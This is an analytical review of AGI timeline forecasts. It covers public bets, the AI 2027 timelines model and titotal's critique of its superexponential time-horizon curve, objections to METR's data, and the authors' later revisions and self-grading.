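In *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a post on the EA Forum, Yarrow (2025) gave about a dozen reasons for the prediction but no probability. One commenter offered another, who had disputed one of the reasons, a bet of up to $10,000 on catastrophes, unemployment, economic growth or energy use, but nobody in the thread accepted. Yarrow wondered whether people with short timelines would just push their dates back five years when 2030 came. One of them replied that they would happily admit to being wrong, but that the most likely reason for there being no AGI by then was a global moratorium, which they were campaigning for. If a moratorium did prevent AGI, that person would owe money under a pay-now bet that made no exception for it.

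Some people take a refusal to bet as a sign that someone believes a forecast less strongly than they claim. One LessWrong user was surprised that so few people accepted Barnett and Besiroglu's terms, since dozens or even hundreds of members with short timelines must have seen them, and suspected a difference between "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". Barnett's explanation was that few readers had studied the benchmarks closely enough to see how easy they were.

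But the terms were also bad for anyone who had to set the stake aside. On the 2030 version, a winner would earn $500 on $1,500 after almost eight years, which is less than 4 per cent a year. Somebody certain of winning could do better in an index fund, and somebody with short timelines had more reason to want the money early. The even-odds version for 2026 was a better test, since a winner would double the stake in under four years.

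Sceptics also refuse to bet. One EA Forum user put the chance of AGI within a decade at much less than 0.05 per cent. When asked to bet on it, they agreed in principle but saw no practical way to do so. They were not sure that the bet would be legal or that a stranger would pay, and did not want to waste money on a stunt. Another user added that anyone with a very low estimate has to worry that the judge will wrongly declare that AGI has arrived. If the chance of that mistake is 1 per cent, it is at least 20 times the sceptic's estimate for AGI itself, so the sceptic can't safely offer odds close to their stated belief.

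Generous odds can overstate a bettor's confidence. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a machine-learning engineer offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years, with a Metaculus question to settle the bet. Taken at face value, the offer implies that the engineer put the probability above 91 per cent. But the engineer said the odds were meant to make a small bet interesting, because a large one was unaffordable.

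Some people now bet on ordinary economic statistics. In September 2025 an EA Forum user announced a $2,000 bet with the superforecaster David Manheim that US unemployment in 2027 would be below 8 per cent. An official figure will settle the bet, so nobody has to decide what counts as AGI, but a recession could push unemployment above 8 per cent even if AI had no effect on jobs.

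## The AI 2027 timelines model and titotal's critique

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI could become superintelligent in 2027. Almost a million people visited its website within a few weeks. One of its supplements uses a computer simulation to forecast the first big step in the scenario. In June, titotal, a computational physicist who blogs under that name, reviewed the supplement and its roughly 300 lines of code, and argued that neither the data nor the project's arguments supported the model's most important curve.

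### Two ways to forecast a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The company must be able to use 5 per cent of its computing power to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has human research engineers, and each copy must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the best engineer. The system doesn't have to decide which experiments are worth running. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe, no deliberate slowdown and no serious disruption to supply chains.

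The simpler of the model's two methods extrapolates METR's time horizon, at 80 per cent success, until it reaches the length of task a superhuman coder would need to handle. It then adds some months for the system to become fast and cheap enough, and subtracts a little because companies have better models in-house than they have released. In the simulation, AI also speeds up AI research, so later months of progress pass faster than earlier ones. The simulation runs thousands of times with inputs drawn from the forecasters' ranges.

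| Input | Central value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Starting horizon | 15 minutes | METR's result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Time for the horizon to double | 4.5 months | A judgement between METR's 7 months (since 2019) and 3.5 months (since 2024), among other rates |
| Shape of the trend | Constant doubling time: 45% (Lifland), 50% (Jurkovic). Shortening: 45%, 40%. Lengthening: 10% each | Judgement |
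| How much shorter each doubling gets, if they shorten | 10% | Judgement |
| Horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (Lifland), 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | Judgement |
| Extra time to become fast and cheap | 4 months | Past price falls, adjusted by judgement |
| Speed-up of algorithmic progress from a superhuman coder | 8.5 times (Lifland), 5.5 times (Jurkovic) | Judgement |

Only the starting horizon is a direct measurement. The two forecasters' required horizons are 20,000 and 250 hours of working time, an 80-fold difference. Lifland chose the higher figure because METR's tasks are tidier than real work. He thought a horizon of six months would be enough on real work.

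Lifland preferred the other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It starts with a forecast of when AI will match the best humans on RE-Bench, a METR test of AI research engineering, and adds the time needed to go from there to real work at an AI company. The forecasters named seven gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without automatic feedback, and estimated each in months of progress at the 2024 rate. Lifland's central estimate for the gap in task length was 18 months, and his estimates for the other six add up to 24.5 months. Two professional forecasters at FutureSearch gave 12.7 months for task length and about 62 for the rest.

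Lifland's estimate for working without feedback shows how these numbers were made. He guessed that removing the benchmark's scoring aids would add 1 to 18 months. He applied a multiplier of 2 to 10 because real tasks are even harder to evaluate, and another of 10 to 50 per cent because a system that had closed the earlier gaps would already have most of the skill. He used OpenAI's model o3-mini to combine the ranges, got roughly 0.8 to 45 months and thought that looked about right. The simulation uses the geometric mean of this range, 6 months, as the median.

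*Comments on AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, objects that this kind of forecast has a poor record because people discover new gaps once AI has closed the ones they listed. One reply was that it was clearer with earlier benchmarks that a perfect score would fall far short of AGI. The model allows for unknown gaps, adding 5.5 months in Lifland's version and 14.7 in FutureSearch's, but nobody can measure gaps they haven't identified.

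The time-horizon method gave both Lifland and Jurkovic a median of 2027. The benchmarks-and-gaps method gave medians of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After allowing for factors outside the model, Lifland settled on 2030, Jurkovic on 2028 and FutureSearch on 2033.

### A curve with a built-in deadline

Most of the dispute concerned the case the authors call superexponential growth, in which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. Later edits to the website did not change the 10 per cent, the 4.5 months or the probabilities, which are the same in *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* as first posted in April 2025.

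The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05, the third about 3.6. By the formula for a geometric series, n doublings take

4.5 × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1 = 45 × (1 − 0.9^n) months

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero, so the total stays below 45 months however many doublings there are. If the doublings start in April 2025, the horizon becomes infinite around the beginning of 2029, even without the speed-up from AI research that the simulation adds. When titotal put 2030 into the formula, he got a complex number with a negative real part for the horizon.

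With this built-in deadline, the starting horizon hardly matters. The table shows how long the horizon takes to grow from different starting points to Lifland's 10 working years, without the research speed-up.

| Starting horizon | Doublings needed | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 seconds | 22.2 | 100 months | 41 months |
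| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

Cutting the starting horizon 60-fold, from minutes to seconds, delays the forecast date by more than two years on the ordinary exponential but by only four months on the disputed curve. A Reddit user ran the simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds and found that the most likely date was still mid-2026, but the median moved to 2035 because many runs used a constant or lengthening doubling time.

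The forecasters disagree most about the required horizon, but on the disputed curve it too has little effect on the date. Lifland's threshold comes only 8 months after Jurkovic's, compared with 28 months if the doubling time is constant. If the curve is right, the date depends mostly on two inputs, the first doubling time and the 10 per cent.

### What titotal objected to

Titotal examined the reasons for the curve, since so much depended on it, and found them weak. AI 2027 had argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks might be easier than going from one-day to two-day tasks. Its 10 per cent figure implies that the later step takes about 60 per cent as long as the earlier one, but titotal saw no evidence for that ratio, or even that the later step would be faster. He thought an amateur could complete a week's programming by following tutorials, whereas a year-long project needs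 experience, and AI systems have far fewer examples of long projects to learn from. The recent speed-up in METR's data was based on few models and might have been a one-off gain from a new kind of training.

The AI 2027 forecasters also suggested that companies were releasing models sooner after training them, and counted this in favour of acceleration. But it would count against it. If older models waited longer before release, more time passed between training one model and the next than the release dates suggest, and progress was slower than the chart shows.

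titotal also ran the model backwards. A model of steady processes should roughly reproduce the past, but the disputed curve, once he included the research speed-up, fell well away from METR's earlier measurements. The speed-up itself behaved oddly. In 2022 it came out at about 0.6, as if AI tools had been slowing research down, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that they had made algorithmic progress 3 to 30 per cent faster.

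Titotal found too little uncertainty in two parts of the model. Every run of the simulation started with a time horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's chart had error bars, and in every superexponential run each doubling took exactly 10 per cent less time than the one before.

The model's written description did not always match its code. The authors had fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, but the simulation instead used dates that the forecasters supplied. (titotal at first said that the write-up left these dates out, but withdrew the claim after learning that a table gave them.) The fit depended on a guess that scores would level off at about 2.0, above the 1.5 that the authors counted as matching the best humans. When titotal estimated the ceiling from the data instead, the fitted curve was already close to it. The "exponential" runs were not exponential over time, because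 the research speed-up applied to them too. A chart that the authors had shared widely, with a caption about doublings getting 15 per cent easier, was not generated by the model.

Finally, titotal drew six curves without endorsing any of them. Someone could defend each curve with a plausible story about which data points to trust.

| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's threshold | Reaches Lifland's threshold |
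|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| Each takes 10% less, plus research speed-ups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Constant doubling at the 2024–25 rate | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Slow acceleration, fitted to all the data | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Constant doubling at METR's long-run rate | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth that levels off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The two fastest curves have since proved too fast. In May 2026 the highest published horizon at 80 per cent success was 4 hours, Naam's figure for Claude Mythos Preview, far below Jurkovic's 250. But this does not settle whether doublings get shorter. Going from 15 minutes to 4 hours takes four doublings, which need 18 months if each takes 4.5 months, or 15.5 months if each takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. AI companies needed a little over a year. That is faster than either curve predicts,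 but these two curves are only two and a half months apart at 4 hours, and METR's margin of error, about a factor of two in each direction, corresponds to 4.5 months either way. METR had also changed its set of tasks in the meantime. The choice of curve matters most for horizons of weeks and longer, where there are no measurements yet.

### What the authors conceded and what they defended

Lifland answered in the comments on behalf of himself and Kokotajlo. They paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and dropped the argument about release dates. Lifland first wrote that the critique would not significantly move their median, then edited the comment to say it plausibly would. The AI Futures Project published a full reply, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, late in the year.

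The odd result for 2022 came from a bug. The speed-up was meant to grow from 1.1 at the start of the simulation to 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrived. Lifland had intended to apply steady percentage growth only to the part above 1, from 0.1 to 7.5, which would make the speed-up 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or 1.87, at the halfway point. The code applied it to the entire speed-up and got √(1.1 × 8.5), or 3.06. This made the middle of the simulation run much too fast and let the speed-up fall below 1 for past dates. Fixing the bug moved the time-horizon model's median about 9 months later.

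Lifland had already revised both methods in May after suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, though titotal had written most of his critique before he saw the new version. Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each change in an appendix. A better treatment of diminishing returns to research added 13 months to the time-horizon median. Using a range instead of assuming that each doubling takes exactly 10 per cent less time than the last, one of the changes titotal had asked for, added only one month. A range widens the forecast but leaves its middle roughly where it was, because lower and higher percentages move the result in opposite directions. Lifland's 37 months become 42 if each doubling takes 8 per cent less time, and 33 if it takes 12 per cent less.

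After all the fixes, Lifland's median under the time-horizon method moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 per cent to about 30 per cent. The AI Futures Project called the change substantial but said that 30 per cent is still a lot.

The authors also admitted that the RE-Bench part had little point and was there partly because they rushed to publish. They apologised for a separate bug in the widely shared chart, but added that the chart's line rose faster during 2025 than the model's central path, so comparing new AI systems with the model instead of the chart would have made the evidence for short timelines look stronger. Their successor model of December 2025 has no RE-Bench component, and according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), it puts full automation of coding about three to five years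 later than the old one.

The AI 2027 forecasters kept the disputed superexponential curve. Lifland now thinks he should have given it a probability above 45 per cent. His main argument is that an AI better than humans at coding tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because the horizon measures task length by how long a person takes. If such an AI will exist at some finite date, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. He also argues that long tasks depend on a few general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI that learns these skills gets better at all long tasks at once.

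The argument about the end point is sound if one accepts the definition, but it does not establish when the acceleration begins. It is equally consistent with a horizon that doubles every seven months until it reaches a year and only then takes off. Lifland's intuition was that the acceleration becomes substantial at horizons somewhere between weeks and months. He also estimated the difficulty of various steps without checking what his estimates implied for the model. Those for tasks of hours and weeks suggested that each doubling takes 7 per cent less effort than the last, while those for tasks of weeks and years suggested 30 per cent less. The authors describe their formula as too aggressive at short horizons on this evidence, and say they kept it because they found nothing better that was as simple.

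They replied that when titotal changed the starting horizon, he should also have changed the doubling time, because they think the horizon's doubling speed depends on how capable AI already is. A forecast that starts at 15 seconds should begin with a doubling time of about 8.4 months instead of 4.5. The horizon then takes 39 months to reach 15 minutes, which delays the forecast date by more than three years. This answers the objection about nanoseconds. It also means that the curve implies specific horizons for past dates, so running it backwards is a fair test.

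With the bug fixed, the curve does better on that test. The superexponential path now comes close to METR's old measurements, while the constant one fits the earliest models worse. The authors attribute much of this to luck, because they had not run the check before publishing. They give such tests limited weight anyway, since the record is one noisy trend assembled from three sets of tasks.

They did not accept that the starting horizon needed a range, because they expected a range to make little difference. But their own footnote suggests that the first few months of data constrain the trend only loosely. GPT-5 had a horizon of 26 minutes in August 2025, which implies a doubling time of about 7 months if the count starts at the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. They get about 4 months by counting from 1 April, when the simulation starts, but the answer should be a little over 5,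 because the interval is slightly over four months and the horizon grew by less than one doubling.

### Objections to the time-horizon data

Both methods use METR's measurements, which some critics rejected altogether. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* argues that METR's tasks are too unlike real work. METR had scored the tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as unclear feedback or a changing environment. No model in its original study succeeded on more than 30 per cent of the messier half, and Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result. About a third of the tasks in the collection that supplies most of the chart also have public solutions, so models may have seen the answers in training.

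Witkin is harshest about the human times. METR took them from 286 successful attempts on 97 of these tasks, about three per task, by people recruited mainly through its employees' contacts. It paid them by the hour, which he says rewarded slow work. But by his account, METR also paid a bonus for success, worth half the hourly rate times the average time for the task, and another for being fastest, worth the full rate times that average. On a task that takes four hours on average, at $100 an hour, a person who succeeds in five hours makes $700, while the fastest, who takes three hours and earns both bonuses, makes $900. So working slowly paid off only for people who did not expect to be fastest.

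In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus and Ernest Davis praise the care that went into the tasks but object to the vertical axis. How long it takes to count the words in a passage, for example, depends mostly on the passage's length. GPT-4 might get half the tasks right in a set averaging 30 seconds and also in a set averaging 20 minutes. Its "4 minutes" therefore depends as much on which tasks METR collected as on GPT-4. They also object that METR's social media posts left out the cautions in its paper, and that other people then applied a result about software to thinking in general.

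A LessWrong commenter made the related point that most of the steepness in METR's trend comes from converting scores into task lengths. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 75 per cent of METR's tasks and GPT-5 solved 70 per cent, but Opus's time horizon was roughly twice as long. The conversion isn't a mistake, but it means a few tasks can change the result a lot. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks between one and four hours, the range in which the leading models of 2025 fell, and notes that their topics are public. A company could improve its score by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

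METR accepts much of this. In METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026), one of the original study's main authors stands by its core results but thinks many people overstate their precision. METR adds that different conventions for human times could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. It also says that top engineers would be faster than the people it timed, which would make the tasks look shorter. Including failed attempts would have made them look longer, but METR left these out because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent, and older ones by less.

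These errors are easier to compare in months. A 20 per cent cut is a factor of 1.25, or about a third of a doubling, which takes a month and a half at 4.5 months per doubling. If METR's testers took twice as long as typical engineers on every task, all horizons are twice as long as they should be and the forecast is 4.5 months too early, but the growth rate is unaffected. Errors that get worse over time distort the forecast more. If newer models have seen more of the answers than older ones had, the growth rate is too high, which makes every later date in the forecast too early.

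Defenders of the measure, including a commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, reply that the trend covers six years and that other sets of tasks also show exponential growth. Witkin responded in the comments at Transformer, which had published his essay, that the other datasets share the same weaknesses and that for many of them the human times are annotators' guesses. The long record is strong evidence that AI has improved quickly at this sort of task. It is much weaker evidence of how well AI will handle messy, unscored work, which a superhuman coder would have to do a lot of.

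### Whether a flawed model is better than none

The AI Futures Project agreed with titotal that many curves fit the data and that the model relied on judgement. But titotal wanted a model to have either a strong theoretical basis or a good record against existing data before anybody used it to make decisions. The AI Futures Project replied that people have to decide anyway, and that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Lifland gave the example of a student choosing whether to go to law school, which takes years and has benefits spread over decades. A student who ignores AGI is in effect using a timeline in which it is far off.

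He had earlier called the model the "least bad" one available and asked what titotal would use instead. titotal had declined to offer an alternative, saying his own dates would also be shaky and would only encourage overconfidence. He recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. As with Yudkowsky's case against biological anchors, the lack of an alternative does not weaken the criticism. But the advice about robust plans is hard to follow without some probabilities. A plan designed for an equal chance of AGI in each of the next thousand years will look very different from one that gives weight to the short timelines of AI company staff.

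*The practical value of flawed models*, a reply on the EA Forum, accepts most of titotal's technical points. Its author had earlier set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero in the code because it looked suspicious. The reply nevertheless argues that extreme uncertainty should leave a real chance of AGI within our lifetimes. It also argues that titotal was criticising the few people who might be reacting too strongly instead of the many who were doing nothing.

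Others worried more about how the equations would affect readers. One LessWrong commenter felt that the technical details were free parameters, adjusted until they agreed with the team's intuitions. The commenter gave those intuitions some weight, but saw them as a different kind of evidence from a plain extrapolation. Lifland said he had tried not to tune the inputs but had probably done so to some extent. He also said that the modelling had changed people's minds, and that Kokotajlo had moved his forecast to 2028 largely because of it. The order of events partly supports the commenter. The team had chosen 2027 for the story from Kokotajlo's median at the time, which rested on general arguments and a crude early version of the benchmarks and gaps model. By the time the fuller model suggested a later date, it was too late to rewrite the scenario, according to a comment on the LessWrong copy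 of *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*.

A defender in the same discussions thought readers should treat the model as a sanity check that the story was consistent with known trends. But nearly any story will pass that check if the forecaster can choose both the curve and its inputs. The website had described the scenario as a best guess and the task as impossible. The supplement showed FutureSearch's later dates next to the authors' own, but it had no prominent warning that the inputs were largely intuitive. Lifland hesitated to add one, partly because he feared people outside the forecasting community would then dismiss the work completely. The page has carried such a warning since December 2025.

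People also argued over whether titotal should have called the model "bad" in his title. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi praised the critique as serious and detailed, and noted that titotal had let the authors comment on it first. But he thought the word "bad" added nothing, since readers would have seen how strongly titotal disagreed without it. The AI researcher Neel Nanda agreed in general but defended titotal's use of the word in this case. Some commenters saw the title as an attempt to lower the standing of *AI 2027*. One suggested that "made up and unjustified" would have been better because it at least makes a claim people can check. Another replied that it would not have summed up the post.

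One commenter argued that anonymous journal reviewers would have caught such problems before publication. The authors had shown drafts to many people and later offered money to people who found errors. They thought a more rigorous version would have taken much longer and reached similar conclusions. Their qualitative conclusion that 2027 was possible did survive, but one misplaced subtraction in the published code had shifted the forecast by nine months.

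How much this matters depends on what a reader used the model for. A commenter on the EA Forum distinguished the claim that nobody should rule out AGI in 2027 from the claim that people should reorganise their lives or budgets around it. A fall from 55 to 30 per cent hardly affects the first claim, but it could change the decision of Lifland's law student, who would still have been in class at the end of 2027.

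## How the AI 2027 authors' dates were revised, reported and graded

Kokotajlo and Lifland kept revising their dates after fixing the bugs in the 2025 model. They moved the dates later until January 2026, when several newspapers reported that the group had postponed the end of humanity. After that, they moved the dates earlier again.

### Why 2027

Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team wrote its first draft in early 2024. By publication in April 2025, his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. The team left the story set in 2027 partly to avoid the trouble of rewriting it and partly because 2027 was still Kokotajlo's most likely single year, according to *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten. Lifland added in the AXRP podcast interview *50* (2026) that everyone on the team saw 2027 as the most likely year or close to it.

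A scenario written step by step tends to reach its outcome earlier than its author's median forecast. One EA Forum commenter compared it to planning a project whose listed steps might add up to four months, when a sensible estimate is six because something unforeseen usually goes wrong. Lifland described a related problem on the AXRP podcast. If something extraordinary has a 3 per cent chance of happening each month, each month will most likely be uneventful, but the chance of at least one such event over two years is 52 per cent. He thought the scenario probably had too few surprises.

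The team chose the name "AI 2027" in an internal survey. Kokotajlo's favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like", after his 2021 post "What 2026 Looks Like". Discussions had convinced him that the title should be short and include the year. He later thought "What Superintelligence Looks Like" would have been better, though that option also had a web address containing 2027.

Yudkowsky disliked the title because he thought the team was giving up credibility in 2027 for attention in 2025. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early on and would probably have changed the name if he had complained before the launch. On the EA Forum, one user feared that people would dismiss the authors as always wrong once 2027 had passed, and would have preferred a date between 2028 and 2030. Another answered that warning people can also be prudent when a danger is less than 50 per cent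 likely to come so soon.

Lifland considered a modal year fair if it fell roughly between the 15th and 85th percentiles and the authors were open about it. They had been fairly open. A commenter on *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* pointed to a front-page footnote explaining that their medians were somewhat later and that the story showed "something like our mode". But the same commenter did not think the page gave Kokotajlo's own median, and people who saw only the title had no reason to look for a footnote. A commenter on *Thoughts on AI 2027* noticed that nobody involved, except perhaps Jurkovic, seemed to expect events to move as fast as in the story.

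### Later, then earlier

The table groups the forecasts by milestone, because a date for an automated coder and a date for TED-AI (which is what the group now means by AGI) can differ by years without the forecasters disagreeing. All the figures except the first are medians.

| Milestone | Stated | Forecaster | Forecast | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence | April 2025 | Whole team | Mode: 2027 or close to it | Kokotajlo's median when drafting began |
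| TED-AI | April 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | The benchmarks-and-gaps method |
| TED-AI | April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | The 2025 model, with an allowance for its faults |
| TED-AI | July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | Corrections to the model, and a METR trial in which AI tools slowed programmers down |
| TED-AI | August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | Greenblatt's analysis, which he broadly agreed with |
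| TED-AI | November 2025 | Kokotajlo | About 2030 | Progress slower than in the scenario |
| TED-AI | November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | Early results from the new model |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | Mostly the new model |
| TED-AI | January 2026 | Lifland | January 2035 | The new model, with a faster takeoff |
| TED-AI | April 2026 | Both | About 1.5 years earlier | Faster progress in coding |
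| Automated coder | January 2026 | Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | The new model |
| Automated coder | January 2026 | Lifland | Early 2032 | The new model, with an allowance for its faults |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Mid-2028 | Faster time-horizon growth, and a lower requirement |
| Automated coder | April 2026 | Lifland | Mid-2030 | Faster time-horizon growth |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | Kokotajlo | November 2027 | New methods |
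| Automated coder | August 2026 | Lifland | January 2030 | New methods |
| Automated coder | August 2026 | Brendan Halstead | January 2029 | His first published forecast |

Most of the figures up to January 2026 come from AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), which also traces Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians back to 2018. Some of the older forecasts are for different events. Kokotajlo's November 2020 forecast of 2030 was for "the point of no return", and his November 2023 forecast of 2027 was for the automation of 99 per cent of remote jobs. Allowing for these differences, his date stayed between 2027 and 2030 for five years, while Lifland's fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2031 in April 2025.

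The new model of December 2025 delayed the forecast mostly because the authors changed their minds about how to model AI progress. With Lifland's central inputs, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to AI giving less help with research before coding is fully automated. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did treating the computation needed for experiments as a constraint. Changes to other inputs added the last year. That year includes the only part of the delay that came from observing AI progress, which was 0.6 years, or about an eighth of the total, because time horizons grew more slowly than predicted.

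Kokotajlo accepted the later dates against his own intuition, which was that an automated coder could not be more than five years away. He also wrote that private information made him expect to revise towards shorter timelines within a few months, which he did. (A forecaster who can predict the direction of the next revision has some reason to make it straight away.)

### The delay in the newspapers

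In January 2026 the Guardian reported that Kokotajlo, whom it called a leading AI expert, had delayed his timeline for the possible destruction of humanity. The Irish Examiner ran almost the same headline, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, and wrote that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The trade site TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s instead of 2027, and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

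Kokotajlo and his colleagues objected to these comparisons. They had thought 2027 the most likely year, while the new dates came from running the December model with every input at its median. The model's website also showed Lifland's inputs by default, so the reports attributed Lifland's dates to Kokotajlo. Some papers also implied that the group had once been confident of 2027. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* avoided this mistake by calling 2027 the most likely year, but still compared it with the new model's dates.

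The Independent explained the revision by quoting a post in which Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be "going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". He added that the group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication, and that his own estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. But the AI Futures Project dates that post to November, before the December model existed. Readers could easily have concluded that the model's dates were later because progress had been slow, but changes to the modelling explained most of the shift.

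The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI moved later by about two and a half years, and Lifland's by about three and a half. The authors admitted that they had made the mistake easy to make by not displaying their old medians or their new mode more prominently. They changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs and added a paragraph about uncertainty to the scenario's foreword. According to a comment under *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, they also wrote to each publication's contact address. One replied and denied that its article contained any error.

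### The revisions of April and August 2026

By April the dates were moving earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) switched to METR's larger set of tasks and added results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This removes about 1.6 doublings, which take six months at his new rate if doublings don't get shorter. His median moved by about a year and a half, so a sizeable part of the change may have come from this judgement. The authors also gave a little weight to researchers at AI companies who still expected automated research sooner than they did. They reasoned that if nobody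 at these companies expected an automated coder by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

The August update added two other ways of estimating what an automated coder requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explained that they did not know which time horizon corresponded to an automated coder, or whether any finite one did. They now gave the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at AI companies. If uplift is u₀ now and the part above 1 doubles every d months, the time until it reaches u₁ is

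d × log₂((u₁ − 1) / (u₀ − 1)) months

Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. That gives 5 × log₂(19), or about 21 months, and a date of May 2028. The full model gives an earlier date because its doublings get shorter as AI takes over more coding and speeds up research.

The forecast depends heavily on present uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study had estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff had put their own uplift at 4 on average. If Kokotajlo's other two numbers stay the same, starting from 1.04 moves the date to the spring of 2030, and starting from 4 moves it to September 2027. The staff surveys also implied a doubling time of about two months, or 3.5 months after a correction for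 an unusually strong model. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The forecasters extended that relationship and guessed how much a company would be earning when it first had an automated coder. They expected revenue growth to slow and put the current rate at fivefold to sevenfold a year, although Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold.

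Methods based on uplift, revenue and time horizons gave Kokotajlo nearly the same date, which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs without calculating what they implied. But the methods were not fully independent. Each only sets the level of capability an automated coder needs, and the same model then calculates when AI will reach that level, so any error in its growth forecast affects all three dates. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* also acknowledges that the authors might have subconsciously chosen numbers that confirmed what they already believed. Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift formula before setting his numbers.

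The August update also made the forecasts conditional on AI development going as fast as technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The group's earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had not allowed for any. It is therefore hard to tell how much of any change since April reflects a new opinion about the technology. Lifland and his co-authors described their timelines as only slightly shorter.

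Kokotajlo and Lifland disagreed less about the near future than their medians suggest. Kokotajlo gave a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2027, and Lifland gave the same chance by June of that year. They gave a 90 per cent chance by April 2030 and October 2070 respectively. Lifland had left some probability on much later dates in case the model was wrong or training data ran short, and he had benefited from similar caution in 2025. Halstead also thought the model was too confident, and lowered its 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

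### Turning a story into a speed

The authors had filled the scenario with figures they could check later. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, published by the AI Futures Project in February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo converted each result into a "pace of progress". A pace of 1 means the quantity grew as fast as in the scenario. If a rise takes twelve months instead of the scenario's six, the pace is 0.5.

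| Quantity | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
| Lead over US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

Taken together, the quantitative results showed progress at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. These results exclude the lead over rivals, which the authors assessed separately as part of the story. At that pace, the takeoff that spans 2027 in the scenario would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

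The 65 per cent figure depends on the averaging method. The authors averaged within categories first, because seven of the fifteen predictions concerned computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. At 84 per cent, and before the allowance for slower growth, the takeoff would run from about May 2027 to the middle of 2028.

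The grade also depends on which forecast the authors compare with reality. METR's 80 per cent time horizon had grown at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the faulty chart that the authors shared at launch.

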